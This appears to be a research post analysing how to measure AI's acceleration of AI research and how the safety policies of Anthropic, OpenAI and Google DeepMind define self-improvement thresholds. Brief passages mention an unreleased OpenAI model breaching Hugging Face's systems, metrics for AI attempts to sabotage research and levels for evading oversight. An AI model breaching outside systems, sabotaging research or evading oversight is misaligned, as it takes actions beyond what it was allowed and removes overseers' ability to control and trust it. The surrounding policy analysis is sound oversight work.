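These answers give rough multiples. If 60 people with the agents are worth as much as 100 without them, each person with them is worth 1.67 without. The labour multiple would be lower, because making people faster is more useful than adding the same proportion of colleagues. For the answer about computing power, Greenblatt's formula gives a labour multiple of about 1.34, which is how much faster people would have to work to make up for losing 30 per cent of their chips. Both results are far below the 4 from Anthropic's poll and fairly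 close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for Anthropic. But nobody at OpenAI had to give anything up, and a team might miss lost colleagues more over two years than over three months.

OpenAI also found that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with its latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports. The result is impressive, but it doesn't measure how much better off the researchers are with the newer model.

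METR advises companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to survey managers or productivity researchers, because they are more used to judging whether a tool is worth its cost. Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than a representative sample. A company could easily survey both groups, and a large gap between their answers would be worth reporting.

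### Code, experiments and releases

Companies can count the code they produce without surveying anyone. The best-known count is Anthropic's, which shows an eightfold rise in merged code per contributor. A 2026 study by He and colleagues reports a much smaller increase, to 2.09 times as many pull requests per developer.

More code does not necessarily mean more finished software, because somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide that users need it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. An evaluator could therefore report a multiple of up to 2.8 if she measured coding activity, but 1.3 if she measured releases.

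OpenAI counts experiments as well as code. By its own figures, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the increase coincided with both heavier use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and more available computing power. Part of the increase might therefore have happened without Codex. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports OpenAI's warning that such figures are easier to collect than to interpret.

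For an AI company, the equivalent of a release is a change that makes it into the next model. Suppose a team used to run 100 experiments a month and adopt five of the changes it tried. With AI, it runs 200 and adopts six. It now runs twice as many experiments but adopts only 1.2 times as many changes, and even 1.2 overstates the gain if the sixth change is tiny. Companies could count adopted changes and estimate how much computing power each one saves. This would measure software progress much better than counting experiments, although the results would come later.

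### Shares of work and hours of agent time

The 26 per cent that Anthropic reports for August 2026 comes from an index it introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

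IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 kinds of work. Claude investigated how staff did each kind and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. In February, less than 1 per cent of the work was at AL4. By August, over 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

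Anthropic reported these figures itself, and used its own model to rate its own model's work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. The boundary between AL3 and AL4 matters especially because about 64 per cent of the work is just below it. If the grader wrongly promoted one AL3 task in ten, the true share at AL4 would be about 19 per cent. A modest improvement in the model could also move a lot of work across the boundary at once, so the rise from under 1 to 26 per cent doesn't mean Claude became 26 times as useful.

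The effect on the labour multiple depends on how long the supervision takes. If the 26 per cent refers to staff time and AI doesn't speed up the rest, staff work 1.35 times as fast when supervising the AI takes no time, and 1.15 times as fast when it takes half as long as doing the work themselves. If supervision takes longer than doing the work themselves, they are slower than before.

OpenAI measures how long its agents run. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour, up from less than one in June. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this is running time, not discoveries or productivity. An agent that runs for eight hours and produces nothing useful adds as much to the total as one that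 fixes a serious bug in the same time.

A second report, published in November, gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day in October. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 3.1 per human workday, because calendar days include weekends. For someone who works five eight-hour days a week, 5.7 per calendar day is about 8 per human workday, so use may have grown by a factor of about 2.6.

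Spending is a little easier to relate to the labour multiple. According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used at least $23,000. The average must therefore be at least about $3,260, or more than $800,000 over 250 working days. Greenblatt's definition limits AI spending to the salary bill. If these researchers earned $500,000 each and the company's costs were anywhere near its prices, it would already be over the limit, and only part of the agents' help would count. (Its costs are presumably lower.)

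### From twice the coding speed to total progress

Suppose a company's trials show that AI has doubled its engineers' coding speed. The table shows the effect on total progress, using the compute bottleneck and software's share from Greenblatt's 2026 formula.

| Quantity | Assumptions | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Coding speed | The speed-up is real, the code is as good as before, and staff have adapted to the AI | 2 |
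| Staff labour | Coding takes half of all staff time, nothing else gets faster, and people do the same mix of work | 1.33 |
| Software progress | The company adds no chips for experiments, and the labour exponent is 0.55 | 1.17 |
| Total AI progress | Software accounts for two thirds of progress, and training compute grows as before | 1.11 |

The company would then make a year's progress in just under 11 months, before allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find. If staff responded to the AI by doing more work that needs code, the labour multiple could be 1.41 and total progress could be 1.14 times as fast.

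Most of the uncertainty comes from how staff spend their time and how much they depend on chips. If coding takes only 30 per cent of staff time and the exponent is 0.3, total progress is 1.03 times as fast. If coding takes 70 per cent and the exponent is 0.7, it is 1.23 times as fast. So a company could know its coding speed-up exactly and still not know whether it is gaining about two weeks a year or more than two months.

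### Trends in what models can do

Benchmark scores reflect progress from every source, so they avoid the chain of assumptions. Epoch AI notes a 40 per cent acceleration in METR's time horizons from October 2024, in addition to the 90 per cent acceleration on its own Capabilities Index. Because the two measures are built from different tests, an acceleration in both makes it more likely that the pace of progress really changed.

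More recently, OpenAI calculated its own version of the index with its internal data. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* gives a slope of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 for the models OpenAI tracks, compared with Epoch's 14 since late 2024. The ratio of the two slopes, 1.17, is an unreliable measure of total progress because they cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. AI was also already helping researchers in late 2024, so Epoch's 14 is not a baseline without AI. If the ratio were used as total progress anyway, Greenblatt's formula would give a labour multiple of about 1.5, but this would fall to 1.3 if OpenAI's slope were one point lower.

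Individual scores are uncertain too. Epoch gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, 154 points, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans about half a year of progress at 14 points a year. If total progress ran 1.11 times as fast, as in the coding example, the index would gain roughly 15.6 points a year instead of 14. Outsiders might need several years of scores to confirm the difference.

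Even a clear acceleration doesn't show what caused it. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. The argument is correct, though it favors Anthropic, which controls such evidence.

### The proposal for fourteen metrics

Since every measure has gaps, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking fourteen of them together. Five involve experiments on AI systems, two are surveys, three come from daily operations and four from company records. About half mainly concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research or which actions they may take without approval. These are the most useful for estimating a multiple:

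| Metric | What the company would record | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute efficiency | How much less computing power a given test score needs each year | Better methods or data unrelated to AI help, and gains that appear only in larger models |
| Staff surveys | Speed-ups on each kind of task, hours saved, and expected effect on AI progress | Novelty, or rising expectations of what AI should do |
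| Researchers' time | Hours spent coding, designing experiments, directing AI and checking its work | New company priorities |
| Use of computing power | The split between training, experiments, the company's own agents and customers | Customer demand |
| Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of all research spending | Chip prices or one very large training run |
| Headcount | Number of researchers on each team and the spread of their performance | Hiring freezes and changes of strategy |

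Several of these measures are easier to interpret together. If computing costs rise from 80 to 90 per cent of research spending, the company may be replacing staff time with agents, or it may have started a huge training run. The split of computing power would show which. The time records would also give the share of time spent on coding, which is only an assumption in the worked example.

Headcount is hard to interpret because automation may not reduce it at first. Chan and colleagues point out that people can become more valuable while part of the work still requires them. A company could therefore keep hiring researchers until AI could do all of their work.

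They also warn that most of their metrics lag behind events, and that a single remaining bottleneck could mislead everyone. If AI can do 95 per cent of the work instantly, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to 20 times. If AI then takes over the last 5 per cent, that limit disappears, but the share of automated work rises by only five percentage points.

It is also unclear when to act on the numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the proposal sets no clear limit on automation, and that the companies publishing such figures have not said which values would make them slow down. Because companies collect most of the data themselves, they could understate automation to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations run some of the surveys and check the results. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators see the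 kind of internal data its own risk assessors use, which could allow such checks.

### What would reveal an environment-making model

With the environment-making model from the earlier example, the same 50 people out of a staff of 1,000 went from producing 5,000 training environments a year to 500,000. Most of the methods would barely detect this increase.

| Method | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Randomised trial of coding tasks | Misses it, unless the tasks include building environments |
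| Survey of all staff | Misses it, because 50 people in 1,000 barely affect the median |
| Survey by team | Shows an extreme answer from one team, which the company might dismiss as exaggeration |
| Counts of code and experiments | Probably miss it |
| Anthropic's index | Rises by at most five percentage points if it follows staff time |
| Success rates for each kind of task | Show it, if someone checks the quality of the environments |
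| Compute efficiency and capability trends | Show faster progress after training, but not the reason |

OpenAI already collects something close to the right figure. Its November report estimates how often its agents complete different kinds of work without help. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 29 per cent at creating environments for training and evaluation. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 43 per cent for building research infrastructure in general. By these self-reported figures, OpenAI's agents are worse at making environments than at most other research work, whereas the dangerous case is an AI that is better at it.

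That is mildly reassuring, but the rate depends on which jobs the researchers hand over, and OpenAI warns that these have changed as the models improved. If staff start giving agents harder environments to build, the rate could stay at 29 per cent while the agents get much better. The rate also leaves out how many jobs the agents attempt, and a high volume can make up for frequent failures if the company's checks are good.

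A better early sign is the staff time spent on each environment that passes the company's checks. Assuming each of the 50 people works 2,000 hours a year, an environment used to take 20 hours of staff time and takes 12 minutes with the new model. A change that large would be obvious in a monthly report, even though the labour multiple would hardly move.

To produce that report, the company would have to log, for every environment:

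- which model or person wrote the task, the setting and the grader;
- how long staff spent making and checking it;
- whether it passed the checks, and why it failed if it didn't;
- which training runs used it, and how much computing power they spent on it;
- how often the model in training passed it at the start and at the end.

Chan and colleagues suggest labelling which parts of a company's research output AI produced, so that the company can trace defects, and the same labels would work for environments. The company would still have to test the models it trains in them, because producing a hundred times as many environments brings no gain if models learn a hundredth as much from each.

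Environments from outside suppliers need the same labels. Otherwise a supplier could be using the AI company's own model to make them without the company knowing. The usual price is $200 to $2,000 per task, and a sudden drop would be a clue, though a supplier might keep its prices the same and take the savings as profit.

Finally, the company should give each new model the same set of requests for environments and have people judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Changes in what staff delegate can't affect that comparison. Fifty requests would be enough to tell a success rate of 29 per cent from one of 80 per cent, and the company could run the test before training anything on the results.

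## Writing a multiple into a safety policy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety policy with at least one level for AI that speeds up AI research. Forecasters can tolerate a loosely worded multiple, but in a policy the wording determines when a company should improve its security, let outsiders see its evidence or hold back a release. Most of the people who interpret that wording work for the company. Anthropic used three wordings of its threshold between February and July 2026.

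### Anthropic: doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and split it into two levels in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

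Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the lower level, though a separate threshold for models that could sabotage the company's work covers some of the same risks. A model would now reach the AI research threshold when Anthropic determined that it could fit two years of "2018 – 2024 AI progress" into one.

Readers pointed out that this was ambiguous, since it could mean doubling the pace at which AI systems improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, specifies that it means the pace of improvement. A footnote explains that doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, which is also Greenblatt's point about the compute bottleneck.

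By his 2026 formula, doubling researchers' productivity makes total AI progress only 1.3 times as fast, and researchers must be 5.3 times as productive to double it. The median answer in Anthropic's staff poll about Mythos Preview was 4. Taken at face value, that would put the company well past a threshold set at doubled productivity but short of one set at doubled progress. Anthropic called the change a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, and the words "AI progress" fit its reading better. But anyone who had read version 3.0 as referring to productivity would have expected new precautions much sooner.

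Version 3.1 also changed the baseline from the rate of progress between 2018 and 2024 to the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Anthropic had estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year in the earlier period, so two years of that progress in one would mean about 1,200-fold growth. In its example of the new baseline, growth is ninefold a year, so doubling the rate means 81-fold growth. A company with that baseline would have to fit more than three years of progress into one to reach the old threshold. It would need to fit in only two to reach the new one, so it would get there much earlier. The ninefold figure is only an illustration, but the choice of baseline can clearly change the threshold a great deal.

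The wording now in force comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8. Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. It also does so if there is "dramatic acceleration", which has these conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities".
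- The new rate must be double "both the rate we'd expect and the fastest rate of extended progress" seen without significant AI contributions. "Extended" means over at least three model generations.
- It must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
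- If the trend continues, it must seem "likely to lead to even greater acceleration". In version 3.1, it was enough that it could.

Version 3.4 added the comparison with the fastest past rate. Suppose a company's best sustained progress before it had useful AI was 10 points a year on some scale. Good ideas have since become scarce, so it would now manage only 4 points a year without AI, but with AI it manages 9. The company meets the main condition in version 3.1, because 9 is more than double 4. Under version 3.4 it would need 20 points a year, double its earlier best.

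Anthropic says it wouldn't want the threshold to apply in such a case because AI might just keep offsetting whatever was slowing progress down. It wants to detect "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and acknowledges that this has been difficult to turn into a usable test. The reasoning is sound for that purpose, but more than half of the company's progress in the example already depends on AI, which is a good reason to worry about oversight even if total progress isn't rising. Progress could also speed up quickly if the cause of the slowdown, such as a chip shortage, went away.

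The threshold also depends on which past years count as free of significant AI contributions. On Epoch AI's index, progress was about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. If Anthropic uses the faster period as its baseline, the pace of progress would have to double from there, to 3.8 times the pace of 2022 and 2023.

### What Anthropic must do at the threshold

Reaching the threshold doesn't automatically stop development. Anthropic recommends that any company at this level make a strong argument that even a powerful state could not steal its models, that nobody inside the company, including the chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe, and that the models don't have dangerous goals. But it says it can't commit to meeting this standard unilaterally. Its own plans, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, include logging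 all critical AI-development work and using AI to search the logs for problems.

Anthropic's firmest duty to delay depends on how close its competitors are. If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In a close race, it could therefore reach its threshold and continue developing and deploying models, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

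The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. At least 200 employees see the full risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, also receive it, but their approval is needed only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

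Outside review is required only when a model has crossed the threshold and the published report omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times. Outsiders would be most useful in judging whether the company has crossed the threshold, but the company normally decides that before it has to call them in.

Anthropic reported in its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the document describing the model's tests and risks) that the model had not crossed the threshold. The model's research abilities were comparable to those of Claude Mythos 5, but it was "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's research scientists and engineers and did not meet the condition for dramatic acceleration.

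Outside estimates for slightly earlier models support Anthropic's finding on acceleration, but the margin depends on the method. Greenblatt guessed that overall progress was about 1.2 times as fast, and Kwa calculated 1.77. With a labour exponent of 0.7, the highest that Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, Kwa's method would give 2.07, which is above the threshold. Accounting for the third of progress that comes from larger training runs lowers this to 1.7.

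### OpenAI: an assistant for every researcher, or five times the pace

OpenAI introduced its levels in April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if, compared with what researchers had in 2024, it is as useful as giving each of them a mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months. In *Preparedness Framework v2*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

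The High level has no multiple, but it can be roughly converted into one. If half of a company's 1,000 employees are researchers, giving each an engineer as an assistant adds 500 people, a 50% increase in staff. Adding people helps less than making existing staff faster, so the labour multiple would be below 1.5 and total progress less than 1.2 times as fast. OpenAI would therefore reach High long before Anthropic's doubling. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, considers the High threshold low enough because models below it aren't frightening in this respect.

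OpenAI asked 28 researchers whether they preferred its latest internal model to a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, which is almost exactly the right question. All but one did. If their preferences are a fair guide to usefulness, the latest model is at or above the High level.

The Critical level is far higher. By Greenblatt's 2026 formula, five times the total progress requires a labour multiple of about 34, which is outside the range where he trusts the formula. If a new generation of models needs better software but no more computing power, a multiple of about 19 would be enough.

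That gap is one reason the complaint in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026) matters. The post objects that OpenAI gives no operational definition of "generational improvement", no way to tell when two steps between models are equivalent, and no number for "several months". Suppose a company used to release one large upgrade every ten months and now releases a small one every two months. Going by release dates, it produces generations five times as fast, but its models may be improving no faster.

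The post's other main complaint is that roughly three years' worth of progress would happen before this condition took effect. If "several months" means six, the company would make 30 months' worth of progress in that time at five times the old pace. Progress made while speeding up to that pace could easily add another six months' worth. The estimate assumes that progress stops accelerating at 5x, which is generous to OpenAI.

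The post contrasts OpenAI's 5x with Anthropic's 2x, but the lower number helps less than it seems, because two years' worth of progress would go by if Anthropic waited to observe a full year at double speed. The main advantage of Anthropic's threshold is that an expected doubling is enough to meet it. OpenAI's other criterion for Critical, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give an earlier warning, but the post argues that this also comes too late, because by then the model can already do AI research better than the best people.

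Measurement error is a bigger problem for a low threshold. The post cites a range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for efficiency gains in training. A fivefold speed-up would shorten that to 0.9 to 2.9 months, which doesn't overlap with the original range, but a twofold speed-up would shorten it to about 2.3 to 7.2 months, which does. A few months of data would give a wider range than these, so even a fivefold speed-up might be hard to confirm quickly, and a twofold one would be much harder.

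The post proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body judges that a model has reached a 50 per cent time horizon of two months. It points out that, in the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only risk category with no outside evaluators.

The proposed limit is simpler than OpenAI's condition, but "two months" still has to be defined. Two working months are about 340 hours, a little under five doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. At the post's assumed pace of one doubling every three and a half months, a model would reach 340 hours around the middle of 2027. The post's estimate of about two years fits better if "two months" counts every hour on the calendar, not just working hours. An evaluator would also need tasks that take people two months, which would be slow and expensive to prepare. The limit could also miss a model that was excellent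 at making training environments but poor at ordinary research, because its time horizon could remain short.

### OpenAI's first Critical model and the rewrite

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. By then it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned training run of that kind, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Much of the work on Astra also had to wait for tighter security.

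This suggests that a threshold can change what a company does, at least when the company has other reasons for alarm. One such reason for OpenAI was that one of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. If all of that came out of a fixed supply of chips for experiments, software progress would be about 8 per cent slower by Greenblatt's 2026 formula.

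OpenAI could act on Astra before release because the cybersecurity threshold describes an ability that evaluators can test on one model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this ability as finding unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and developing ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The fivefold condition for self-improvement instead depends on how a whole company has performed over several months.

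OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, parts of which date from 2023. When it rated Astra Critical on September 1, it still linked to the April 2025 version.

### Google DeepMind: acceleration without a number

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) defines two levels for AI research, neither of which uses a multiple. A model reaches the acceleration level when the company has used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level when it can do the whole job of any Google research team that works on making AI more capable, at about the same cost.

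Google recommends security level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. These levels come from a scale that RAND, a research organisation, devised for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Google chose the lower level for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from models combined with the company's ways of working, so someone who stole only the model would gain less.

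This reasoning would offer little reassurance about a model that makes training environments, because a thief who copied its 500,000 environments could use them without having the model. A company with such a model would have to protect the environments as carefully as the model's weights.

Leaving out the number prevents anyone at Google from putting off action by arguing that progress is only 1.9 times as fast. But because "substantially" could mean 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate, outsiders can't show that Google should have acted.

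Timing is also a problem. An internal governance body must accept a written argument that the risk is acceptable before high-risk internal use begins, and such use includes automating AI research. But it becomes clear only in hindsight that a model has reached the acceleration level, and by then much of the high-risk use will already have happened.

Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its capability levels. It can base them on tests and expert assessments, and can also consider its own records of how much AI speeds up its research. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the level and prepare a response. If they decide that it is still far away and the risk is acceptable, they may raise the threshold. That's reasonable if a test turned out to be too easy, but it also means that the only result of an alert may be a higher threshold for the next one.

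Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels for some risks, but the relevant one concerns a model's ability to evade oversight, not how much it speeds up research. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the tracked levels but calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

### The same questions for all three

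| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is multiplied? | Total AI progress, by 2 | For Critical, the speed of producing a generation of models, by 5; High has no multiple | AI progress, by an unstated amount |
| Compared with what? | Progress without significant AI help, both as expected now and at its fastest over at least three model generations | 2024 | "Historical rates" |
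| Over what period? | Two years' progress in one, observed or expected | Several months | Not stated |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether models reach the levels | An internal governance body |
| Does it warn in advance? | Yes, if staff foresee the doubling | High does; the fivefold condition doesn't | Only through the alert thresholds |
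| Would it catch an environment-making model? | Possibly, if staff foresee or measure its effect | High might, depending on how OpenAI judges usefulness; Critical probably wouldn't | After progress has sped up, or earlier if the alert tests cover environments |

The entry for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is based on the launch of o3 and o4-mini, the first under the 2025 framework. OpenAI reported that the group had reviewed the models' test results and determined that neither model reached High.

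Anthropic's policy is the most likely to cover the environment-making model. Its test doesn't depend on what employees would typically have done, so all 500,000 environments can count, and building them is clearly automated engineering. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. A model that tripled the speed of software progress would make algorithms improve 27-fold. With the usual growth in computing power, effective compute would then grow 81-fold in a year, which normally takes two years and is exactly double the rate. A slightly weaker model would fall short, and so would this one if Anthropic's fastest past progress had been any quicker than in the example.

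The model would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold condition. If software and computing power contribute equally, as in the same example, software progress would have to run nine times as fast to make total progress five times as fast. For High, the result depends on whether OpenAI looks at how much the model helps each researcher, which is very little, or at its effect on the company. OpenAI's levels, like Anthropic's and Google's, include no direct test of the environments a model makes.

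### Thresholds that depend on rivals

All three companies leave room to do less if their competitors do less. Anthropic separates its own plans from what it recommends for the whole industry. Google writes that its measures would protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. The May critique of OpenAI points to a clause that lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to remain more protective than the other developer.

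The companies have a real problem, because careless developers will determine how fast AI advances if the careful ones stop. But a threshold for faster AI research is most likely to matter during a close race, when these exceptions are also most likely to apply.

One solution is the same rules for everyone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that company policies such as the Preparedness Framework may eventually have to become widely mandated standards, perhaps with outside auditors, as Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed international technical standards that would include shared measures of progress towards self-improvement and rules on human oversight that trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI*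 (2026). Shared measures would partly address the complaint about undefined generations. But each government would decide whether to adopt the standards, and OpenAI doesn't intend them as a system for licensing or approving models.

A later OpenAI proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the exact threshold for the first check, and what a company must do to pass it, remain undecided. To help judge when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Companies can compare perplexity across models more easily than "generations". But training environments improve a model through reinforcement learning, after it has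 learned to predict text. Perplexity might therefore hardly change even if a model that makes these environments had started a period of rapid progress.
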